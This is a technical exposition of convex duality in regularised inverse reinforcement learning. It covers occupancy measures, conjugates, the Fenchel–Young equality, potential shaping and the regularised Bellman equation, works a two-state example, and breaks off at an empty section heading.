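# Convex duality in regularised inverse reinforcement learning: which rewards explain a given behaviour

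## The inverse problem and the convex analysis it needs

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and a description of how the world responds to actions, and looks for the reward functions under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists typical uses, such as a labour economist inferring workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, or an engineer using recordings of expert helicopter pilots to find a reward that would train a machine to fly the same way.

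Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and how many depends on what the analyst assumes about the agent. If the agent simply maximises reward, its behaviour may reveal almost nothing about that reward. Convex analysis characterises the fitting rewards exactly when the agent instead maximises reward minus a strictly convex penalty on its action probabilities. The optimal behaviour is then the gradient of one convex function, and the rewards that explain a behaviour are the generalised gradients of another. Under conditions that need checking, each behaviour corresponds to exactly one class of interchangeable rewards.

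Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and then to economists of the 1970s who inferred utilities from choices. Stuart Russell posed the general version for learning agents in 1998. Two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which treated degeneracy, the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour, as a key issue in every version of the task. Any reward that fits is enough for someone who only wants to imitate the agent. Cao and colleagues point out that predicting behaviour in a changed environment is harder, because two rewards that explain the same behaviour in the original environment can lead to different behaviour in the new one.

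### States, policies and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process is the standard model of the agent's world. It has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition law $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The first state comes from a distribution $\nu_0$. A reward $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 weights a reward received $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

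Policies are awkward to optimise over directly. A change to the action in one state shifts how often the agent reaches all the others, so the total reward is not a linear function of the policy, and in general not a concave one either. The remedy is to describe behaviour by its occupancy measure,

$$\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

the normalised discounted frequency of each state-action pair. One can picture a clock that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each action: $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance that the last action before the stop was $a$, in state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one. In these terms the normalised discounted reward is just $r\cdot\mu$, the sum of $r(s,a)\mu(s,a)$ over all pairs.

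Some vectors of frequencies are impossible. An agent cannot spend all its time in a state that it rarely enters. The possible ones are those that balance the flow through every state:

$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

Together with $\mu\ge 0$, these equations define the set $\mathcal M$ of occupancy measures. This set is a polytope, a bounded convex set with flat faces, and it lies in a lower-dimensional slice of the space of all vectors because the flow equations hold exactly. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the policy. That total is zero in a state the agent never visits, and the usual convention is to make the policy uniform over actions there.

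The running example has two states and two actions. "Stay" always keeps the agent where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is $1/2$, and the agent starts in either state with probability $1/2$. The observed agent chooses "move" with probability $3/4$ in state 1 and "stay" with probability $3/4$ in state 2.

Its occupancies follow from one flow equation. State 2 receives $(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ from the initial distribution and $\gamma\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac38$ from the agent's choices, for a total of $\tfrac58$. State 1 has the remaining $\tfrac38$. Splitting each state's total 3 to 1 between the actions gives the table.

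| State | Stay | Move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/32 | 9/32 | 12/32 |
| 2 | 15/32 | 5/32 | 20/32 |

We can check this with the equation for state 1. Its total should be $\tfrac{8}{32}$ from the start plus half of the inflow, which is $\tfrac{3}{32}$ from staying and $\tfrac{5}{32}$ from moving back. This gives $\tfrac{8}{32} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{32} + \tfrac{5}{32}\right) = \tfrac{12}{32}$, as required.

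### Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Estimating the behaviour is a separate task from inverting it. Cao and colleagues note that an analyst can estimate the policy and the transition law by counting, given a long enough record of an agent that tries every action. So suppose for now that both are known exactly, and hence that $\mu$ is too. The inverse problem is then to find the rewards that make $\mu$ optimal.

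A reward of zero explains any behaviour, because every policy then earns nothing and is therefore optimal. Any other constant reward works for the same reason. Many non-constant rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Take an agent that always heads for state 2. A reward of 1 for each step in that direction explains this, and so does a reward of a million, or a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 and 50 for staying in state 2. Cao and colleagues mention a way to construct such rewards, which is to assign a positive number to the observed action in each state and zero to every other action. This always works if the number is the same in every state, because the agent then collects the largest possible reward at every step. They allow the numbers to differ, but then the construction can fail. With 50 for moving out of state 1 and only 1 for staying in state 2, the agent would do better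 to return to state 1 and collect the 50 again.

The unregularised theory fails in the opposite direction for the agent in the example, which mixes its actions. A pure maximiser uses two actions in the same state only when they have equal value. This agent uses both actions in both states, so the two actions must have equal value in each state, which makes every policy optimal. The only rewards that explain this agent are therefore the ones that would explain any agent, even though it clearly favours state 2.

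Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit by adding further preferences. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer on the field, one of these was a penalty on the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. This method does produce an answer, but the answer depends a good deal on the preferences added. The regularised theory instead changes the assumption about the agent.

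### What the regulariser stands for

A regulariser $h$ is a convex function of the action distribution in a state, and the agent pays it as a cost. The agent now maximises

$$r\cdot\mu-\bar h(\mu),\qquad \bar h(\mu)=\sum_{s}\Big(\sum_a\mu(s,a)\Big)\,h\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the same cost averaged over the states the agent visits. The commonest choice is negative Shannon entropy, $h(p)=\tau\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, with $\tau>0$ as its strength. (The convention is $0\log 0=0$, and logarithms are natural.) It is lowest when the agent spreads its choices evenly and highest, at zero, when the agent is certain. The two-state example uses this regulariser with $\tau=1$. Its agent splits 3 to 1 in both states, so $h$ is about $-0.562$ in each and $\bar h(\mu)$ has the same value.

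*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that the cost remains convex when written as a function of $\mu$. This needs proof because the policy is a ratio of occupancies. Specifically, $\bar h$ is convex if $h$ is, and strictly convex if $h$ is. When the cost is strictly convex, each reward has exactly one optimal occupancy measure.

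This already rules out constant rewards, including zero, for the agent in the example, whose policy isn't uniform. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2021) observe in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a constant reward and an entropy penalty has only the penalty left to minimise, so it acts uniformly at random. A constant reward therefore explains only the uniform policy.

The literature interprets the regulariser in several ways, though whether real agents' objectives include such a term is a separate question. One interpretation is bounded rationality, where an agent with limited capacity to work out which action is best spreads its choices more evenly than a perfect maximiser would. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) adopts this interpretation. Another is that the entropy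 term represents the agent's preference for randomness for its own sake.

The third interpretation has no penalty. Econometricians who work on dynamic discrete choice assume that a random shock, which the analyst can't observe, changes the payoff of each action at each step, and that the agent sees the shocks and then always picks the best action. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, this agent has the same policy, for the same reward, as an agent with an entropy bonus of strength 1. The two agents produce identical distributions of states and actions, which is convenient for computation but means that no amount of behavioural data can show which kind of agent produced it. The mathematics that follows is the same under any of these interpretations.

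### Convex functions and their conjugates

A function $f$ is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points: $f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x')\le\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')$ for all $x,x'$ and all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It is strictly convex if the inequality is strict whenever $x\neq x'$ and $0<\lambda<1$. Convex analysis lets functions take the value $+\infty$, and this small liberty does a lot of work, because it allows a constraint to become part of a function. The indicator function $\delta_C$ of a convex set $C$ is 0 on $C$ and $+\infty$ outside it. So instead of maximising $r\cdot\mu-\bar h(\mu)$ over the occupancy measures, one can set

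$$f=\bar h+\delta_{\mathcal M}$$

and maximise $r\cdot\mu-f(\mu)$ over all vectors. Nobody would choose a vector outside $\mathcal M$, since it costs infinitely much. For the regularisers in use here $f$ is also proper, meaning that it is finite somewhere and never $-\infty$, and closed, meaning that the region on and above its graph contains its own boundary. The theorems below need both.

A convex function can have corners, where there is no single slope. A subgradient of $f$ at $x$ is a vector $g$ with

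$$f(x')\ \ge\ f(x)+g\cdot(x'-x)\quad\text{for every }x'.$$

In other words, $g$ is the slope of an affine function that touches $f$ at $x$ and never exceeds $f$. The set of all subgradients at $x$ is the subdifferential $\partial f(x)$. Where $f$ is differentiable, it contains only the gradient $\nabla f(x)$. At a corner it contains a range of slopes, and at some other points it can be empty.

If $x$ lies in $C$, the definition of a subgradient of the indicator function of $C$ reduces to $g\cdot(x'-x)\le0$ for every $x'$ in $C$. Geometrically, this means that no move from $x$ within $C$ makes progress in the direction of $g$. The vectors $g$ that satisfy this condition form the normal cone of $C$ at $x$. For a square in the plane, the normal cone contains only the zero vector at an interior point and is a quarter-plane at a corner.

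The unregularised inverse problem has no penalty, so $f$ is just $\delta_{\mathcal M}$. A reward $r$ explains $\mu$ when no move from $\mu$ within $\mathcal M$ increases $r\cdot\mu$, that is, when $r$ lies in the normal cone of $\mathcal M$ at $\mu$. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this description in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. A cone contains every positive multiple of its members, so the scale of the reward can't be determined, and they fix it by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. A constant reward can still satisfy these constraints, so they need additional measures to exclude it.

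The second ingredient is the conjugate of $f$, also called the Legendre–Fenchel transform:

$$f^*(y)=\sup_x\ \big(y\cdot x-f(x)\big).$$

When $y$ is a reward and $x$ is an occupancy measure, this is the problem the agent solves, and $f^*(r)$ is the best regularised return that reward $r$ allows. The conjugate is always convex because it is a maximum of functions that are affine in $y$. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states in its preliminaries that the conjugate of the indicator function of a set $C$ is the support function $\max_{x\in C}y\cdot x$, so without a penalty $f^*(r)$ is the ordinary optimal return. A strongly convex penalty (one with at least some fixed positive curvature everywhere) makes this maximum differentiable in $y$, and some authors therefore call the conjugate of a regulariser a smoothed max operator.

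Conjugating twice gives back the original, $f^{**}=f$, when $f$ is convex, proper and closed. No information is lost on the way from behaviour to reward space. The same identity yields one more reading of the regulariser, from *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022). Write $\bar h(\mu)$ as the supremum over $\Delta r$ of $\mu\cdot\Delta r-\bar h^*(\Delta r)$ and substitute it into the agent's objective:

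$$r\cdot\mu-\bar h(\mu)=\inf_{\Delta r}\ \big((r-\Delta r)\cdot\mu+\bar h^*(\Delta r)\big).$$

The right-hand side replaces the penalty on behaviour with an opponent who may subtract $\Delta r$ from the reward but incurs a penalty of $\bar h^*(\Delta r)$ for doing so. The agent maximises its objective under the opponent's worst choice of $\Delta r$. An agent that hedges against a wrong reward therefore maximises the same quantity as one that prefers randomness.

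### The Fenchel–Young equality

The definition of the conjugate gives an inequality at once. Since $f^*(y)$ is at least as large as $y\cdot x-f(x)$ for any particular $x$,

$$f(x)+f^*(y)\ \ge\ x\cdot y\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

This is the Fenchel–Young inequality, and the case of equality is what inverse reinforcement learning needs. For finite $f(x)$, equality holds when $x$ attains the supremum, so that $y\cdot x-f(x)\ge y\cdot x'-f(x')$ for every $x'$. Rearranged, that reads $f(x')\ge f(x)+y\cdot(x'-x)$, which is the definition of a subgradient. Because $f^{**}=f$, the same argument works with the roles of $x$ and $y$ exchanged. For a closed proper convex function, then,

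$$f(x)+f^*(y)=x\cdot y\iff y\in\partial f(x)\iff x\in\partial f^*(y).$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the theorem from R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis* (1970) and apply it to $f=\bar h+\delta_{\mathcal M}$. The middle statement becomes "$r$ is one of the rewards that explain $\mu$" and the last becomes "$\mu$ is optimal for $r$". These are obviously equivalent in words, but the theorem expresses each as a statement about the derivative of a specific function, so one can compute with it. The slack in the inequality, $f(\mu)+f^*(r)-r\cdot\mu$, is the best possible return minus the return of $\mu$, so it measures the suboptimality of the behaviour under that reward.

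### One state, two actions

With a single state there is no future to worry about, and everything fits on a line. Let $x$ be the probability of the first action and $y$ the reward of the first action minus the reward of the second. Only this difference can matter, because raising both rewards equally adds the same amount whatever the agent does. With Shannon entropy at $\tau=1$ the penalty is

$$f(x)=x\log x+(1-x)\log(1-x)\quad\text{for }0\le x\le1,$$

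and $+\infty$ elsewhere. Its slope is $f'(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, the logit of $x$, or log-odds. To find the conjugate, maximise $xy-f(x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $y=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, hence $x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$, and substituting this back leaves

$$f^*(y)=\log(1+e^y),\qquad (f^*)'(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

The second function is the sigmoid, which maps a reward difference to the optimal behaviour. Its inverse, the logit, maps a behaviour to the reward difference that explains it.

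An agent that picks the first action with probability $x=3/4$ has log-odds $y=\log3\approx1.099$. Here $f(3/4)\approx-0.562$ and $f^*(\log3)=\log4\approx1.386$, and their sum equals $xy=\tfrac34\log3\approx0.824$. Under the same reward, an agent that flips a fair coin has $f(1/2)\approx-0.693$, so the sum is 0.693 while $xy$ is only 0.549. The difference of 0.144 is the regularised return that the coin-flipper gives up.

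The slope diverges at both ends. Regularisers with this property are called steep. The penalty is zero at $x=1$ but has no subgradient there, so no finite reward difference explains an agent that never picks the second action.

Without the penalty, $f$ is the indicator of the interval from 0 to 1, and its conjugate is $\max(0,y)$, which has a corner at $y=0$. Every $x$ from 0 to 1 is a subgradient of the conjugate at that corner, so the zero reward explains every behaviour. The slope is constant on each side of the corner, so every positive $y$ gives $x=1$, and the size of the reward can't be recovered from the behaviour. An entropy penalty of strength $\tau$ replaces the corner with the smooth curve $\tau\log(1+e^{y/\tau})$, which tends to $\max(0,y)$ as $\tau$ shrinks to 0. The reward difference $y$ that explains $x$ is then $\tau\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, which also fixes the scale of the reward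 if $\tau$ is known.

The same formulas also describe Kang's agent with random shocks. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks of unit scale follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid, so the first action has the higher payoff with probability $\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$. If the shocks have mean zero and the second action's reward is set to zero, the conjugate $\log(1+e^y)$ is the expected payoff of whichever action turns out better.

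The result is similar with more actions. For a vector $q$ of action values, the conjugate of negative entropy is the log-sum-exp function $\log\sum_a e^{q(a)}$, and its gradient is the softmax, which gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{q(a)}$. If the penalty is relative entropy from a reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, each exponential is weighted by $p_{\text{ref}}(a)$. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) gives the conjugate as $\frac1\beta\log\sum_a p_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\beta q(a)}$, where $\beta$ is $1/\tau$ in this report's notation.

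With more than one state, the logit does not determine the reward. The agent in the two-state example favours state 2 at odds of 3 to 1 from either state, so heading there must be worth $\log3$ more than the alternative, counting everything that follows. A reward of $\log3$ for each step toward state 2 produces those odds. So does a reward of $2\log3$ for every step that begins in state 2, whichever action the agent takes there, because that reward arrives one step later and the discount factor halves it. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future reward as the fundamental challenge of the inverse problem.

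## Computing the optimal behaviour from a reward

To test whether a reward explains a behaviour, an analyst first has to solve the ordinary problem: find the behaviour that is optimal for that reward, and then compare. With a penalty $h$ on the policy, this forward problem is

$$f^*(r)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\ \big(r\cdot\mu-\bar h(\mu)\big).$$

The reward term and the constraints are linear and the penalty is convex, so this is a convex program, and a general-purpose solver can handle small instances directly. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this form for the entropy penalty, as a linear program plus a term for the conditional entropy of the action given the state. Before relying on the program, we need to prove that every feasible $\mu$ comes from a policy and that the solution is unique.

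### From policies to occupancy measures and back

The flow equations follow from adding up probabilities over time. The agent starts in state $s$ with probability $\Pr(s_0=s)=\nu_0(s)$, and is there at time $t+1$ with probability $\Pr(s_{t+1}=s)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\Pr(s_t=s',a_t=a')$. We multiply the first equation by $1-\gamma$ and the second by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t+1}$, then sum over all times. The left side becomes the state's total $\nu(s)=\sum_a\mu(s,a)$, which gives the flow equation for $s$.

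So every policy produces a solution of the flow equations. For the converse, take any $\mu\ge0$ that satisfies them and divide by the state totals to get a policy $\pi$. Substituting $\mu(s',a')=\nu(s')\pi(a'\mid s')$ turns the flow equations into a linear system for the totals alone:

$$\nu(s)=(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\nu(s')\,P_\pi(s\mid s'),$$

where $P_\pi(s\mid s')$ is the probability that the policy leads from $s'$ to $s$ in one step. Two solutions of this system would differ by a vector whose absolute values sum to at most $\gamma$ times the same sum. Since $\gamma<1$, that vector is zero. The true state frequencies of $\pi$ solve the system, so they are the totals $\nu$, and $\mu$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$.

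Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit this correspondence to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. They call it one-to-one, but it is not if a policy never reaches some state, because changing the policy's actions there leaves $\mu$ unchanged. The program then cannot determine what the agent would do in that state. Their 2024 paper rules this out by assuming that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed frequency, which holds if each state has a positive starting probability. In the two-state example, each state's total is at least $(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, whatever the agent does.

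We can write the flow equations using two linear maps, $E$ and $P$. For a function $\eta$ of the state, $(E\eta)(s,a)=\eta(s)$, and $(P\eta)(s,a)$ is the expected value of $\eta$ at the next state after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The flow equations are then $(E-\gamma P)^{\top}\mu=(1-\gamma)\nu_0$.

### Reward changes that leave behaviour alone

Suppose the agent receives an extra $\eta(s)$ whenever it acts in state $s$, and pays $\gamma\eta(s')$ on arrival in the next state $s'$. Along any trajectory the discounted extras cancel in pairs:

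$$\big(\eta(s_0)-\gamma\eta(s_1)\big)+\gamma\big(\eta(s_1)-\gamma\eta(s_2)\big)+\dots=\eta(s_0).$$

The change adds the value of $\eta$ at the starting state to the agent's total reward. The agent did not choose that state, so it has no reason to act differently. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that these changes, known as potential shaping with $\eta$ as the potential, never alter the set of optimal policies. Jeon and colleagues prove the same for regularised problems, where the argument still holds because the penalty does not involve the reward. They write the potential with the opposite sign, and their formula for the expected version omits the $\gamma$ in front of the next state's potential, which is needed for the terms to cancel.

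For rewards that depend only on the state and action, the shaping changes are the vectors $(E-\gamma P)\eta$, and they form the subspace $U$. For any $\mu$ in $\mathcal M$,

$$\big((E-\gamma P)\eta\big)\cdot\mu=\eta\cdot(E-\gamma P)^{\top}\mu=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0\cdot\eta.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\mu$, so every element of $U$ has zero inner product with the difference between any two occupancy measures. Geometrically, $U$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal M$. $U$ also contains the constant rewards, because a potential of $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state gives the constant reward $c$.

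Different potentials give different reward changes, because a potential $\eta$ that gave no change would equal $\gamma$ times its expected next value for every state and action. Its largest absolute value would then be at most $\gamma$ times itself, hence zero. So $U$ has dimension $|S|$. A reward has $|S||A|$ entries, which leaves $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions once rewards that differ by an element of $U$ count as the same. The occupancy measures have the same dimension, because they satisfy $|S|$ independent equations in $|S||A|$ unknowns. This second count assumes that $\mathcal M$ contains a point with every entry positive, which the uniform policy supplies if the agent can reach every state. If the agent can't reach some state, $\mathcal M$ has a lower dimension, and any change to the rewards in that state makes no difference, including changes outside $U$.

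Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Cao and colleagues about policies that give every action positive probability, under an entropy penalty. For any such policy and any choice of expected future return from each state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with those returns. The rewards that explain the policy therefore have $|S|$ degrees of freedom, one for each state.

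In the two-state example a reward has four entries, and both $U$ and $\mathcal M$ are two-dimensional. With potentials $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the reward changes by $\tfrac12\eta_1$ for staying in state 1, $\eta_1-\tfrac12\eta_2$ for leaving state 1, $\tfrac12\eta_2$ for staying in state 2 and $\eta_2-\tfrac12\eta_1$ for leaving state 2. Setting $\eta_1=0$ and $\eta_2=2\log3$ turns a reward of $\log3$ for each step that ends in state 2 into a reward of zero for both actions in state 1 and $2\log3$ for both actions in state 2. The original and changed rewards are the two that produced the same 3-to-1 odds earlier, and they belong to the same reward class.

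### Why the penalty is convex, and where it is strictly convex

The penalty $h$ is convex in the policy, but the program needs convexity in $\mu$. Take two occupancy measures $\mu$ and $\mu'$, with state totals $\nu,\nu'$ and policies $\pi,\pi'$, and mix them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. In state $s$ the mixture has total $\nu_\lambda(s)=\lambda\nu(s)+(1-\lambda)\nu'(s)$, and its policy is

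$$\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid s)=w\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)+(1-w)\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\qquad w=\frac{\lambda\nu(s)}{\nu_\lambda(s)}.$$

The weight $w$ usually differs from $\lambda$, since the policy that visits the state more often counts for more. Convexity of $h$ gives $h(\pi_\lambda)\le w\,h(\pi)+(1-w)\,h(\pi')$ in that state. Multiplying by $\nu_\lambda(s)$ removes the awkward ratio:

$$\nu_\lambda(s)\,h(\pi_\lambda)\ \le\ \lambda\nu(s)\,h(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\nu'(s)\,h(\pi').$$

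Summing over states shows that $\bar h$ is convex. The inequality holds with equality at a state where only one of the two measures is positive, and a state where both are zero contributes nothing to the sum.

Two of the main papers on regularised inverse reinforcement learning disagree about whether $\bar h$ must be strictly convex when $h$ is. Jeon and colleagues remark that it need not be, though they cite proofs that it is for Shannon entropy and for one member of the Tsallis family, which generalises Shannon entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reply in a footnote that, by their own proposition, $\bar h$ is always strictly convex when $h$ is.

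Whether $\bar h$ is strictly convex depends on the set on which it is defined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof starts from any two distinct non-negative vectors, but strict convexity fails on that set. Multiplying $\mu$ by a constant $c>0$ multiplies the state totals by $c$ and leaves the policy unchanged, so $\bar h(c\mu)=c\,\bar h(\mu)$. The function is therefore linear along every ray from the origin, and a strictly convex function cannot be linear on a segment. Jeon and colleagues define $\bar h$ for arbitrary probability distributions over state-action pairs, which excludes this scaling, but strict convexity still fails. If the state totals in the running example change from $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac58$ to $\tfrac12$ each while the 3-to-1 splits stay the same, the penalty is about $-0.562$ at both endpoints and at every point between them. This applies to Shannon entropy too, so the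 proofs that Jeon and colleagues cite can only hold on a smaller set.

That smaller set is $\mathcal M$. The altered vector in the example is not an occupancy measure, because an agent with those splits must spend exactly $\tfrac38$ of its time in state 1. In general, if $h$ is strictly convex and equality holds in the inequality above, then $\pi$ and $\pi'$ agree in every state that both agents visit. Both agents have the same starting distribution, so they visit the same states at time 0 and act alike there. Their states at time 1 then have the same distribution, and the argument repeats for every later step. The two occupancy measures are therefore equal, so for two different points of $\mathcal M$ the inequality must be strict somewhere.

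Jeon and colleagues' caution was thus correct for the set they wrote down. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proposition is correct when restricted to $\mathcal M$, which is enough for the optimum to be unique because the program optimises only over $\mathcal M$.

### Penalising the policy or the occupancy measure

One could also penalise $\mu$ directly. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, compare two entropy penalties that are easy to confuse:

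$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\log\mu(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\log\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\nu(s)}.$$

The first is the negative joint entropy of states and actions. The second is the negative conditional entropy, which is $\bar h$ for Shannon entropy at $\tau=1$. The first exceeds the second by $\sum_s\nu(s)\log\nu(s)$, so an agent with the joint penalty gains by spreading its time over the states as well as by randomising its actions. The joint penalty is strictly convex on all non-negative vectors, so the dispute about strictness does not apply to it.

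Neu and colleagues work with the long-run average reward per step and state that their theory carries over to discounted problems. They find that the two penalties lead to solutions of similar form, both involving the advantage $A$ of an action, which is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Under the joint penalty, the optimal *frequency* of a state-action pair is proportional to a reference frequency times $\exp(A/\tau)$. Under the conditional penalty, the same formula holds for the *probability* of the action within its state.

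Under the joint penalty, one finds the values by minimising a single log-sum-exp over all state-action pairs. The conditional penalty instead gives one log-sum-exp equation per state, which links that state's value to the values of its possible successors. These equations closely resemble the Bellman optimality equations, the standard recursive equations of reinforcement learning, and the standard algorithms apply to them with small changes.

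The two penalties also lead to different behaviour. With $\tau=1$ and a reward of $2\log3$ for every step that begins in state 2, an agent under the conditional penalty heads for state 2 with probability $\tfrac34$, wherever it starts. Under the joint penalty, solving the program by hand gives a probability of about 0.708 for the even starting distribution. The probability is exactly 0.6 if the agent always starts in state 2, and about 0.788 if it always starts in state 1. An agent that starts in state 2 spends most of its time there anyway, and the joint penalty pushes it to leave more often. With a penalty on the policy alone, the starting distribution affects how often the agent visits each state but not how it acts there.

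Neu and colleagues also give a different proof that the conditional penalty is convex. They compute the gap at $\mu$ between the penalty and its tangent plane taken at another point $\mu'$ (the Bregman divergence). This gap equals $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi'(a\mid s)}$, the relative entropy between the two policies, averaged over the states that $\mu$ visits. Relative entropy is never negative, so the penalty never falls below its tangent planes and is therefore convex. They use the same gap to analyse learning algorithms. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update moves the policy. Its exact version repeatedly solves the convex program with this gap as the penalty, and they prove that it converges to the optimal policy. They warn that policy gradients with an entropy bonus use approximations that can break the convexity, so the method may settle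 on a poor policy or fail to converge.

### The optimal behaviour is a gradient

The conjugate $f^*$ is finite for every reward, because $\mathcal M$ is bounded and so is $\bar h$ on it. By the Fenchel–Young equality, the subgradients of $f^*$ at $r$ are the occupancy measures that are optimal for $r$. Strict convexity on $\mathcal M$ leaves only one of them, and a finite convex function with a single subgradient at a point is differentiable there. Hence

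$$\nabla f^*(r)=\arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\ \big(r\cdot\mu-\bar h(\mu)\big).$$

Raising the reward of one state-action pair by a small amount $\varepsilon$ therefore raises the best achievable return by about $\varepsilon\,\mu(s,a)$, because the agent collects the extra reward as often as it already visits the pair. The agent will also adjust its behaviour slightly to visit the pair more, but near an optimum the gain from this adjustment is of order $\varepsilon^2$, so it does not affect the derivative.

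Without a penalty, $f^*$ can lack a gradient where two deterministic policies tie for the best return, just as $\max(0,y)$ has none at $y=0$.

### The regularised Bellman equation

The formula for the gradient doesn't yet say how to compute it, since $f^*$ is itself the value of the program. For a penalty on the policy, the computation breaks up by state. Let $h^*$ be the conjugate of $h$ over the action distributions in a single state, which for Shannon entropy is the log-sum-exp function $\tau\log\sum_a e^{q(a)/\tau}$. Let $V(s)$ be a guess at the best discounted sum of rewards minus penalties from state $s$ onward, and write

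$$q_V(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\qquad (TV)(s)=h^*\big(q_V(s,\cdot)\big).$$

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin developed this framework in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2019). The regularised Bellman equation, $V=TV$, differs from the ordinary one only in that $h^*$ replaces the maximum over actions.

Solving it by repeated substitution works because $T$ is a contraction, a result that *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) attributes to Geist and his co-authors. The proof needs two facts about $h^*$. It is non-decreasing, as *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* notes, and adding a constant to every entry of $q$ adds the same constant to $h^*(q)$. If two guesses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, their action values differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, and therefore so do the updated guesses. Each sweep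 through the states shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$ or better, and exactly one function $V^*$ satisfies the equation. With $q^*$ for the action values that belong to $V^*$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)=\nabla h^*\big(q^*(s,\cdot)\big).$$

*Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) uses the same two functions for planning, with the conjugate to pass values up the search tree and its gradient to choose actions. When $h$ is strongly convex, the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, so the error in the policy is at most proportional to the error in $q$.

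The connection between $V^*$ and $f^*$ takes one line of algebra. The flow equations make $(1-\gamma)\nu_0-(E-\gamma P)^{\top}\mu$ zero for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal M$, so its product with any function $V$ is zero too and may be added to the objective for free:

$$r\cdot\mu-\bar h(\mu)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0\cdot V+\sum_s\nu(s)\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,q_V(s,a)-h\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)-V(s)\Big].$$

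By the definition of $h^*$, the bracket is at most $(TV)(s)-V(s)$. With $V=V^*$ that bound is zero, and the policy $\pi^*$ attains it in every state at once. Therefore

$$f^*(r)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0\cdot V^*,$$

and the occupancy measure of $\pi^*$ is $\nabla f^*(r)$. The gradient of the large conjugate comes from the gradients of the small ones, followed by one linear system to turn the policy into frequencies.

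The same identity gives a stopping rule. For an imperfect guess $V$, the difference $f^*(r)-(1-\gamma)\nu_0\cdot V$ lies between the smallest and largest entries of $TV-V$. When those two entries are close, further sweeps will hardly change the answer.

The difficulty of each sweep depends on $h$. Jeon and colleagues consider penalties of the form $h(p)=-\lambda\sum_a p(a)\phi(p(a))$ for a suitable decreasing function $\phi$, and know of closed-form policies only for Shannon entropy and a few members of the Tsallis family. For the other penalties of this form, the policy in each state depends on one unknown normalising number, which must make the probabilities sum to 1. The probabilities all fall as that number rises, so a bisection search in each state will find it.

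### The values in the two-state example

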